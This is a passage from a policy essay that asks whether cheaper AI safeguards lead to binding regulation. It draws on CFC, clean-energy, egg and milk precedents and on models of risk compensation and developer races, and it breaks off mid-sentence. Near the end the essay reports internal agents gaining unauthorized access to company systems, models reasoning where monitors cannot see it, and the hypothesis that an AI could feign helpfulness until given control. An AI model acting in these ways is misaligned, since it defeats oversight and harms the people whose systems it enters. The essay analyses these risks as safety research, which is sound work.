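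The United States also tried the political half of the theory with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The act offered large incentives for clean energy, with much of the investment in Republican and swing districts, partly to win lasting support from both parties. Surveys of more than 5,000 people in 2024 found that residents near a new project were more likely to have noticed it but no more likely to credit President Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that 49 percent of respondents gave their governor at least some credit and 41 percent gave Biden some.

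Congress repealed part of the law in 2025. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* notes that 14 House Republicans who had asked their leaders to keep the tax credits all voted for the bill that would repeal them. Research from the Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute, concludes that such investment does not automatically sustain its own political support. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) still recommends subsidies before carbon taxes, arguing that Americans use so much carbon-intensive energy that an immediate tax would provoke a backlash. That order may be right, but the repeal shows that even very large subsidies can fail to lead to a carbon tax.

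### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The outcome differed between spray cans, which had a cheap substitute, and refrigerators, which did not.

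The history of spray cans in the United States is close to what premise 3 describes. Consumers began boycotting CFC sprays, and in 1975 SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs. Its competitors followed, switching to other propellants or to pumps and sticks. By the time federal agencies banned nonessential uses in 1978, almost every American company had already switched. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's spray industry led a switch of its own, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

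Most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays. European manufacturers denied that alternatives were available, although the sprays they sold in the United States contained no CFCs. By 1987, a cheaper substitute had been on sale for twelve years, but most European governments had not required it. Cosmetic and household sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals that year, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone.

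DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators. By the late 1970s it had identified several possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s it stopped funding the research. Its chairman Richard Heckert later wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Political pressure had also eased. The National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

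In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence the next year and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

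At that point nobody could buy replacements for the CFCs used in refrigerators. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that the two largest American producers expected safety tests to take at least five more years. One promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. According to the trade magazine ACHR News, DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company introduced its first products in 1991.

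No one expected the substitutes to be cheap either. In 1987, an expert team assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that they would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a projection of five to ten times. But the CFC accounted for a tiny part of the price of the final product. If a refrigerator held 200 grams of a CFC costing $1.50 per kilogram, the CFC cost 30 cents, and a substitute at ten times the price would have added $2.70 to a product worth hundreds of dollars. The treaty needed a substitute that customers could afford, and a credible estimate of its price was enough.

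Historians and participants disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. The company said it had followed the science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit mattered more. The American ban on CFC sprays had left producers with too many factories and thin margins. The substitutes were hard to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could charge more. But customers would buy them only if governments took cheap CFCs off the market. On this account, DuPont wanted the rule partly because the substitutes were expensive.

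DuPont also feared a law that applied only in the United States, since American producers had already lost about a fifth of the world market because of the spray ban. This fear explains why the company told Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis requiring "unilateral regulation", a statement that Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, presents as obstruction. A firm can oppose a national rule and support a global one for the same commercial reason. Some observers have suggested that expiring patents on CFCs were the real motive, but DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

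The timing fits Maxwell and Briscoe's account better, because DuPont supported limits a year before aircraft measurements firmly tied the Antarctic ozone losses to chlorine. Without the ozone hole, though, DuPont would have had little reason to expect a rule. The price of substitutes can't explain the change. DuPont had stopped working on them, and they were no cheaper in 1986 than in 1980, when the EPA proposed wider limits and got nowhere. But the evidence of harm and the public's alarm about it had grown.

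After the treaty, cheaper solutions appeared that its negotiators had not expected. Electronics companies, unwilling to wait for DuPont's new solvent, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 percent of the former uses had switched to the next family of fluorinated chemicals. The rest had moved to entirely different technologies, contained the chemicals better, or stopped. Meanwhile, governments repeatedly tightened the treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

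### Cage-free eggs

Karnofsky's favorite precedent comes from animal welfare. Groups funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and protested against those that refused. He told 80,000 Hours that this method works only because some measures are cheap for companies and still help animals substantially.

Both the low cost and the protest are necessary. Suppose a chain buys 10 million eggs a year, cage-free eggs cost 5 cents more each, and a protest would cost the chain $2 million in lost sales. A pledge to buy only cage-free eggs would cost $500,000 a year, so the chain signs. If the eggs cost 25 cents more, the pledge would cost $2.5 million a year and the chain would probably refuse. Without a protest, it has no commercial reason to spend even $500,000. Making the standard cheaper reduces the pressure campaigners need to apply, but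 they still need to apply some.

Companies also don't always keep their promises. In July 2025 Karnofsky, speaking from memory, put adherence at "like 50%, maybe more", and said that campaigners had gone back to protest against companies that fell short. Partial adherence is still a considerable success for hens, because each hen outside a cage is better off whatever happens to the others. It may do much less to reduce AI misuse, because a criminal refused by one company can try another.

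Laws on hen housing did not simply follow from company pledges either. California voters approved more space for hens in 2008, before the main wave of pledges in the mid-2010s, and in 2018 they voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. Some other states passed similar laws, but Congress has never required cage-free eggs nationally. The pledges may have made the later state laws easier to pass by showing that large buyers could cope.

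### Pasteurized milk

Milk pasteurization is the best historical case for premise 3. In the late nineteenth century, raw milk spread typhoid, tuberculosis and other diseases through American cities. In 1893 the merchant Nathan Straus began opening depots in New York that sold pasteurized milk to poor families at subsidized prices. Commercial dairies later invested in the process and brought its cost down. In 1908 Chicago became the first large American city to require pasteurization, except for milk from cows that had passed a tuberculosis test. New York followed in the 1910s.

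Subsidy came first, then cheaper commercial production, then the mandate, as Steinhardt's argument requires. But besides lowering the price, the depots gave doctors a group of children to observe, which helped show that pasteurized milk saved lives. Straus also campaigned for laws, and he had to answer physicians who believed that heating ruined the milk's nutritional value or gave dirty dairies an excuse to stay dirty. Lowering the price could not have answered those objections, which took evidence about children's health and fifteen years of effort to overcome.

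### How AI differs

In all of these cases, people outside the industry could see or measure the harm, though sometimes late. City health departments counted typhoid deaths. Antarctic stations recorded a drop in ozone of about 20 percent in 1981, but nobody published the finding until years later, and the public took notice only when it had the image of a hole. The worst harms from AI, by contrast, have not happened yet. A classifier that stops a would-be poisoner cannot distinguish him from a curious student, so its owner can count refusals but not the disasters they prevented. The ozone treaty owed more to measured harm than to price, which is a further reason to put better measurement ahead of cheaper classifiers.

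The comparison with solar power is also weak because a safeguard classifier adds to the cost of running a model instead of replacing something more expensive. Solar panels replace coal plants, and once they produce electricity for less, buyers choose them without any rule. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* gives the example of Georgetown, a conservative Texas city that switched to renewable power in 2015 because it promised lower and more stable costs. Even if research brings the cost of a classifier close to zero, running the same model without it still costs less, so a company needs some other reason to install it, such as a law, a lawsuit or a customer who asks for it. RLHF, which did improve the product, spread much as solar power has.

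Pasteurization is a closer match because, like AI safeguards, it is an extra step that a careless seller can skip. But pasteurized milk serves the same purpose as raw milk and keeps longer, while a chatbot with safeguards gives the same answers most of the time and occasionally refuses a request it should have answered.

Cheap safeguards may also lack the industry support that policy sequencing depends on. Solar manufacturers lobbied for stricter targets, and DuPont supported a treaty that would create a market for its new chemicals. When Reflection AI gives away the instructions for installing its probe, it reduces other companies' costs and gives them less reason to oppose a mandate, but nobody earns money from a mandate to use free software. Companies that sell audits or tests would earn money from a rule requiring them, so they are more likely to lobby for one, as solar manufacturers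 did. Their lobbying would help laws on testing more than laws on safeguards.

Finally, the older hazards stayed much the same while governments debated them. Chlorine kept destroying ozone in the same way, and the typhoid bacterium did not evolve to survive pasteurization. AI systems, by contrast, change within months, and attackers look for ways around each new safeguard. If the sequence took 5 to 18 years, as it did for carbon pricing, and began in 2026, it would end between 2031 and 2044.

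Regulators had to keep revising their work even though the hazard was stable. The fluorinated gases that replaced some CFCs proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to phase them down only in 2016, about 25 years after DuPont began selling them. They could do this under the existing treaty because it had started with modest controls and set up expert panels to recommend changes. An AI law that named one cheap safeguard and had no procedure for updating it could go out of date before most companies had installed the safeguard.

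## Whether cheaper safety leads developers to take more risk

Risk compensation can make premise 4 false even if a safety method works as intended. If a monitor halves the accidents that agents cause per job, and the company then gives them twice as many dangerous jobs, it will have as many accidents as before. The best-known evidence about risk compensation comes from cars.

### Evidence from cars

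In 1968 the US government issued 29 safety standards for cars, covering features such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Effects of automobile safety regulation*, concluded that the standards had not cut deaths at all. He argued that some people would have bought safer cars without a law, and that drivers who felt protected took more risks. He found that more people inside cars survived, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

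Later studies mostly found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), a public health paper, goes further and calls Peltzman's results "proven to be erroneous".

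Seat belt laws allow a fairly clean test, because a belt protects only the people in the car. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for this, although belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. They found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most of their estimates showed no rise in other traffic deaths. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates showed a rise in states that had tightened a weaker law.

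Some results favor Peltzman. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes Pope and Tollison's 2010 study of NASCAR racing, which found that a mandatory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race went up.

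AI companies are probably more like racing drivers than commuters. Going slightly faster may win a driver the race, whereas speeding saves a commuter only a few minutes. The racing drivers crashed more with the restraint but were still better off, because it protected them in the extra crashes. An AI catastrophe, however, would also harm people who had no say in how much risk the developer took.

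### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, used a simple model to work out when compensation should be large. People outside an AI company do an amount of safety work $S$. The company then chooses $C$, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely the company deploys it. The chance of survival, meaning that the AI causes no catastrophe, is

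$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

Survival is certain if $C$ is zero and becomes less likely as $C$ rises. Doubling $S$ lets the company double $C$ at the same risk.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the company. Survival is worth $C + k$, where $k$ measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The company therefore maximizes

$$(C + k)\,e^{-C/S}$$

A higher $C$ makes survival more valuable but less likely. At the best choice these effects balance, so the derivative with respect to $C$ is zero:

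$$e^{-C/S}\left(1 - \frac{C + k}{S}\right) = 0$$

The exponential is never zero, so $C + k$ must equal $S$, which gives $C = S - k$. If $S$ is less than $k$, this would be negative, and the company does best by choosing $C = 0$. Otherwise, the chance of survival is

$$P = e^{-(1 - k/S)}$$

If $k = 0$, the company considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe. The chance of survival is then $1/e$, or about 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does, because the company uses all of the extra safety to increase capability.

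Safety work does harm if $k$ is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case. With $k = 1$, raising $S$ from 2 to 4 leads the company to raise $C$ from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from about 0.61 to 0.47. Keeping $C$ at 1 would have raised survival to 0.78, but raising $C$ is rational by the company's own standards because its expected benefit is then 1.89 instead of 1.56.

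Making a technology safer can lead to more accidents, because more people use it. Trammell points out that this happened in aviation. If airplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer planes would crash.

The result does not depend entirely on the exponential curve. In reply to a reader, Trammell tried $P = 1 - C^2/S$, under which the first small increases in capability add almost no risk. With $k = 0$, the company chooses $C = \sqrt{S/3}$, and the chance of survival is two-thirds whatever $S$ is.

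### Limits on capability

The harmful result assumes that the company can always gain more by raising $C$. That stopped being true in aviation once planes were reasonably safe. Flying them recklessly would have saved passengers little time or money, so further safety work made each flight much safer. A law can have the same effect by limiting capability or deployment. The table compares a company that faces no limit with one that cannot raise $C$ above 1, using $k = 1$ for both.

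| Safety work $S$ | $C$ without a limit | Survival without a limit | $C$ with a limit of 1 | Survival with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.90 |

With the limit, raising $S$ from 2 to 4 raises the chance of survival from about 0.61 to 0.78, because the company cannot use the extra safety to go further. This works only if the limit is lower than what the company would otherwise choose. If the limit were 5 instead of 1, the company would still choose 3 when $S$ is 4, and the chance of survival would still fall to 0.47.

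The effect also depends on what the law limits. Suppose it allows any level of capability as long as the chance of survival is at least 90 percent. The company can then raise $C$ to about 0.105 times $S$. If $S$ doubles from 2 to 4, the company doubles $C$ from 0.21 to 0.42, and the risk stays at 10 percent. This is far safer than no law, but further safety work leads to more capable AI without reducing the risk.

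Trammell suggests pushing for policies that both raise $S$ and cap $C$. None of the American laws and bills described earlier sets a general cap on capability. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, a better safeguard could justify releasing a more powerful model. A law that required every company to install a probe would raise $S$ without capping $C$.

The argument about price puts cheap methods first and binding rules afterwards, but in Trammell's model cheap methods are most useful once the rules exist. The period between the two need not be dangerous if companies respond slowly. Trammell notes that after a system is made safer, risk is lower until its developer has raised capability or deployment to match.

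### Whether developers are holding back

A reader of Trammell's post objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". A company can speed up in response to better safety only if fear of an accident was slowing it down. If companies are already building and selling AI as fast as they can, safety work makes the result safer. Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not holding companies back much in 2024, but expected this to change if AI came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks. OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training its most capable models suggests that at least one company had begun to hold back.

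Responsible scaling policies explicitly tie the development or release of more capable models to safety protections. Under a policy like Anthropic's earlier one, cheaper protections make a pause less likely. That may be worthwhile if the protections work, but releasing a more capable model then offsets part of their benefit. Trammell suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have had a similar effect by making companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

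He recommends work that would make a system much safer if its developer was going to release it anyway, but would help less with a more powerful system that the developer is holding back out of fear. By that standard, a cheaper classifier for chatbots already on sale is a good project, while a monitor that would lead a company to let agents run a power grid is riskier.

Mistaken confidence increases the danger. If the company believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses $C = 2S - k$. With $S = 2$ and $k = 1$, it sets $C$ at 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. A company could make this mistake if it relies on a probe that performs well against recorded attacks but that nobody has yet tried to defeat. The reader who raised the point about restraint thought that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the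 risks are, which makes it less likely that one overconfident company presses ahead. That argument favors Steinhardt's cheaper tests over cheaper safeguards.

### Races between developers

Unlike Trammell's company, which has no rivals, the two states modeled in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compete to build a powerful military technology. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety lowers a state's performance in the race by one unit. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If one state wins safely, the other gets $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ measures the enmity between them.

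Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance is enough to win. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If both states also know each other's capability, the leader chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. If the lead is only 0.09, it chooses 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk.

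Emery-Xu and colleagues hold fixed the amount of performance a developer gives up for each unit of safety, but the same reasoning works when that amount is smaller. Suppose each unit of safety reduces performance by only $c$ units. The leader picks the highest safety level $s$ at which its rival gains nothing by overtaking. To overtake, the rival has to cut its safety to $s - \Delta/c$, which is also its expected payoff if it does so. If it stays behind, it expects $(1 - \eta)s$. Setting the two payoffs equal gives $s = \Delta/(c\eta)$. With a lead $\Delta$ of 0.09, cutting $c$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 1, which eliminates the risk of disaster.

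Cheaper safety works so well here because neither state can respond by building something more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states choose what to deploy. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. In an example with low enmity, the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, the leader waits, and if its rival catches up, both use weaker versions. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes the race more dangerous. Further reductions then make it safer.

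When enmity between states is high, they are more willing to deploy dangerous versions of a technology anyway, so safety work is more likely to help. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe advise researchers that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing a partial safety improvement until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead.

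GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* applies the same concern to AI companies. It describes a breakthrough that lets everyone align many AI systems with little loss of performance. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy may be just as risky as before. The two race models suggest that such a breakthrough helps if companies were cutting corners to keep up with a rival, but can backfire if danger was the only reason they had not released something more powerful.

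There is a little experimental evidence on the motive to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people compete by choosing between safe and unsafe development, and varied how much they personally stood to lose by taking risks. Falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices. Executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently. If they behave similarly, a safeguard that adds 1 percent to a company's costs is less likely to lead to unsafe choices than one that adds 24 percent, because it is less likely to put the company behind.

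Low cost also weakens an argument in the EA Forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe). The post argues that without regulation, careful companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless companies will ignore them and take the lead. But a probe that costs almost nothing slows careful companies very little. The post proposes combining safety research with rules that bind everyone.

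Savings on safety are less reassuring when they come from cheaper computing, which also makes capability cheaper. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers who divide their computing between safety and performance. If safety takes a growing share of that computing as systems become more capable, cheaper computing is likely to reduce safety.

### Crowding out

Outside safety work can also fail because it replaces the developer's own, an effect economists call *crowding out*. Suppose a company wants four units of safety work and would pay for all of them. If a nonprofit supplies two units free, the company pays for only the other two and moves some of its safety staff to product development. The total is still four units, so the AI is no safer. In risk compensation, the total rises, but the company uses the improvement to release something more dangerous.

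In the basic model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state bears the full cost of its own safety but gets only part of the benefit, so it invests less in it. With enmity of 0.9 and equal contributions from both sides, a state that knows neither side's capability may invest 45 percent less.

Crowding out is most likely where companies already have a commercial reason to do the work. A company with a large computing bill wants a cheaper classifier anyway, and Anthropic and Reflection AI developed their probes without waiting for outsiders. Outside researchers who help small firms install safeguards or who develop independent tests will probably replace less of the companies' own work. Crowding out also does less harm if a company keeps a fixed safety budget, as Redwood Research's model allows, because it will spend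 what it saves on other safety measures.

### Whether cheap fixes weaken demand for rules

Voters and legislators may also worry less about a problem if they hear it has a cheap solution. A company could point to a classifier with 1 percent overhead and tell Congress that it has dangerous requests under control. Legislators might then drop a stricter bill, even though the classifier does nothing about a model that pursues its own aims.

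Suppose a modest law would prevent 1 unit of harm and a strict law would prevent 10. Before the cheap fix appears, the modest law has a 20 percent chance of passing and the strict law has a 10 percent chance, so the expected benefit is 1.2 units. Now suppose the fix raises the modest law's chance to 50 percent but lowers the strict law's chance. The expected benefit falls to 1.0 if the strict law's chance drops to 5 percent, but rises to 1.3 if it drops only to 8 percent. Whether the fix helps can therefore depend on a small difference in the strict law's chance of passing.

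Nobody seems to have measured whether news of a cheap AI safeguard changes support for AI laws. The November 2026 exit poll found widespread concern about AI and data centers ten months after Anthropic published its cheaper classifiers, but few voters can have heard of the classifiers. After the 1978 ban on CFC sprays, the EPA failed to win wider limits on CFCs. The ban had solved part of the problem, which may have reduced the pressure to do more, but scientists had also lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, so it is unclear how much the ban contributed to the failure.

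Advocates of cheaper methods can reply that a working fix makes a rule look achievable. Legislators are reluctant to require something nobody knows how to do, and opponents lose a good argument once a competitor is doing it at low cost. European spray manufacturers denied that alternatives to CFCs were available, which supports this reply. They would have had little reason to do so if they had expected a cheap alternative to make governments less interested in a ban.

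But in that case the alternative and the proposed ban addressed the same danger. A cheap classifier can likewise make a rule against misuse look achievable. It does much less to support a rule about models that deceive their developers, because opponents can still say that nobody knows what such a rule should require.

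## Whether methods made cheap today will work on more capable systems

Premise 4 can also be false if a method that works on today's models does not work on later ones. Researchers made classifiers and probes cheap on the models of 2025 and 2026, but a law passed in 2028 would apply to the systems companies are selling in 2030. Many critics of the argument about price accept that cheap methods spread faster, but expect them to fail on the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

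### Safety tax functions

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who trained as a mathematician, describes the problem with a curve. A *safety tax function* gives the safety investment $S(C)$ that a technology needs at each level of capability $C$. He measures both in the same unit, such as dollars spent so far, so the tax at any level is

$$\tau(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

Engineers can solve some problems once. After they learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use the same materials in much larger buildings. In such cases, $S$ levels off and the tax shrinks as $C$ grows. Other problems grow with the technology. In computer security, each new kind of software gives attackers new openings, so defenders always have more work to do. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them still reduces efficiency a little.

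The table shows the tax for three imaginary technologies.

| Kind of problem | Tax after $10 billion spent on capability | After $100 billion | After $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved once, for $2 billion | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Ongoing, at a constant rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ongoing, with a peak | 5% | 80% | 10% |

For the technology with a peak, total safety spending has to rise from $0.5 billion to $80 billion while capability spending rises tenfold. After that, safety spending has to rise by only another $20 billion.

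Cotton-Barratt guesses that whether developers and governments will manage to pay the safety tax depends most on how high it peaks. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent of capability spending should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reaches a thousand times capability spending would take extraordinary coordination. A sudden peak is harder to meet than a gradual one, because almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while. A short peak may be easier to accept than a long one. He also asks how high the tax stays once the technology is mature, since competition will have had time by then to weaken any restraint.

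Safety is also a matter of degree, so he draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people might tolerate. When people understand a danger well, the curves lie close together, and a little more spending adds a lot of safety. The curves for AI may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a 5 percent tax could be ample or nearly useless.

The savings on Anthropic's classifiers reduce the peak tax only if developers need classifiers at that point. If the tax there is 80 percent and classifiers account for one percentage point of it, making them free leaves a tax of 79 percent.

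Cotton-Barratt expects risk to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build a power base or run a leading research laboratory in secret. One that hid inside an AI company would have to keep outwitting staff who were looking for it and controlled the hardware. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment, and developers may know how to build minds that need little oversight. Between those two stages, AI may speed up capability research much more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure.

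He holds this view tentatively, and it depends on AI becoming good at the judgment that safety research requires. One reader saw only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligent systems would be competent at philosophy by default, even if they were trying to do what people wanted. If they lack that competence, the tax could stay high for much longer.

Cotton-Barratt wants more political work now, so that governments and companies can agree to pay a high safety tax later. But he still wants researchers to work on the less capable systems that come first, since nobody can deal with the danger from those systems afterwards. Cheap methods could be useful during that earlier period even if they contribute little when the tax is highest.

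### How a cheap method can fail

A method can stop working. Many companies monitor an agent by having another model read the reasoning the agent writes as it plans. This fails if the agent does its important thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found many of these properties weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

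A method can also keep working but become more expensive. Suppose a monitor one-tenth the size of today's agents can follow what they are doing, adding about 10 percent to the computing bill. If future agents make plans that only an equally capable model can understand, monitoring them will add about 100 percent. Cheaper chips would not lower that percentage, because they reduce the cost of both the agent and the monitor.

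Finally, a cheap method may address a danger that is no longer the main one. The classifiers that Anthropic made cheap screen for customers who want help with weapons. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had asked for a weapon, so a filter on customers' requests would have had nothing to block. If agents acting on their own become the larger threat, making such filters even cheaper will do little to reduce the total risk.

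### The case that present methods will fail

The most pessimistic argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would kill everyone. Engineers usually improve a safeguard after seeing it fail, but he argues that with such a system they would have to succeed on the first critical try, because no one would be left to fix the safeguard after a failure.

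Developers therefore have to build and test their methods on systems too weak to be lethal, then trust those methods on stronger ones. Yudkowsky considers this move a drastic change of conditions. A more capable system has options that the weaker one lacked, and probably new ways of thinking.

He adds that some problems may not appear in advance. A system that cannot overpower its developers gains nothing by trying, so it may cooperate whatever its aims are. Even Karnofsky, who is far more hopeful, told 80,000 Hours that an AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful, harmless and honest until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Monitoring would detect no bad behavior before then, because there would be none.

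In a 2022 post, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described what he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will extend to many fields beyond its training, while its alignment will not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favored people who left more descendants but produced brains that can do physics and invent contraception. On his account, a bridge collapse can correct a false belief about engineering, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong aim. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that even a badly designed training environment tends to make a model smarter, because general intelligence is useful for almost any task, whereas alignment is a much narrower target.

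Yudkowsky also thinks that AI abilities may grow quickly and break many safeguards at once. Developers would then have no time to repair one safeguard while relying on the others.

MIRI judged in its January 2024 strategy statement that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it put policy work and public communication ahead of research. Later that year, it adopted the goal of shutting down frontier AI development worldwide. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will see a cheaper classifier as a distraction and a law that requires one as a poor substitute for halting development.

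Karnofsky thinks the pessimists picture success as a "logistic" curve, on which effort achieves almost nothing until it nears a threshold. In symbols,

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - x_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $x$ is the amount of good safety work, and $x_0$ is the amount that gives an even chance. Let $x_0$ be 10. Raising $x$ from 2 to 3 then raises the chance from 0.03 percent to 0.09 percent, while raising it from 9 to 10 raises the chance from 27 percent to 50 percent. Someone who thinks humanity is at 2 will see little value in modest improvements, and someone who thinks it is at 9 will see a great deal.

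Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand the pessimists' view and failed. He suspects they assume that every misaligned AI ruthlessly pursues a single aim. He points out that people have plenty of bad drives, yet most people still do useful work and follow the rules. He therefore distinguishes systems that are only misaligned from those that also seek power.

MIRI's argument also applies much better to misaligned AI than to misuse. A person who wants to poison a reservoir does not become more cunning when the chatbot he consults improves, although he may use other AI systems to help him attack its safeguards. Society can survive many kinds of misuse and learn from them, so developers can repeatedly fix a misuse classifier after it fails, except where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, as with some biological weapons.

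The claim about speed looks weaker than it did in 2022. Karnofsky noted in July 2025 that researchers had already had more than two years to study systems capable enough to be interesting but not to take over, which many people had not expected. This does not rule out a jump later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that dangerous abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

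Good behavior from models so far is compatible with today's safety methods either working or failing on more capable systems. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current large language models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones.

### Gemini's probes and longer inputs

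Google DeepMind has measured how a cheap method performs when conditions change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect people asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with hacking. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because long ones require far more memory and computing, then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Handling such long inputs is one way models have become more capable.

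The results for five detectors were as follows:

| Detector | Attacks missed in short inputs | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Redesigned attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for attacks | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

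An attention probe gives each token a score and a weight, and takes the weighted average over the whole input. As the input gets longer, the harmful part has less influence on that average. The redesigned probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

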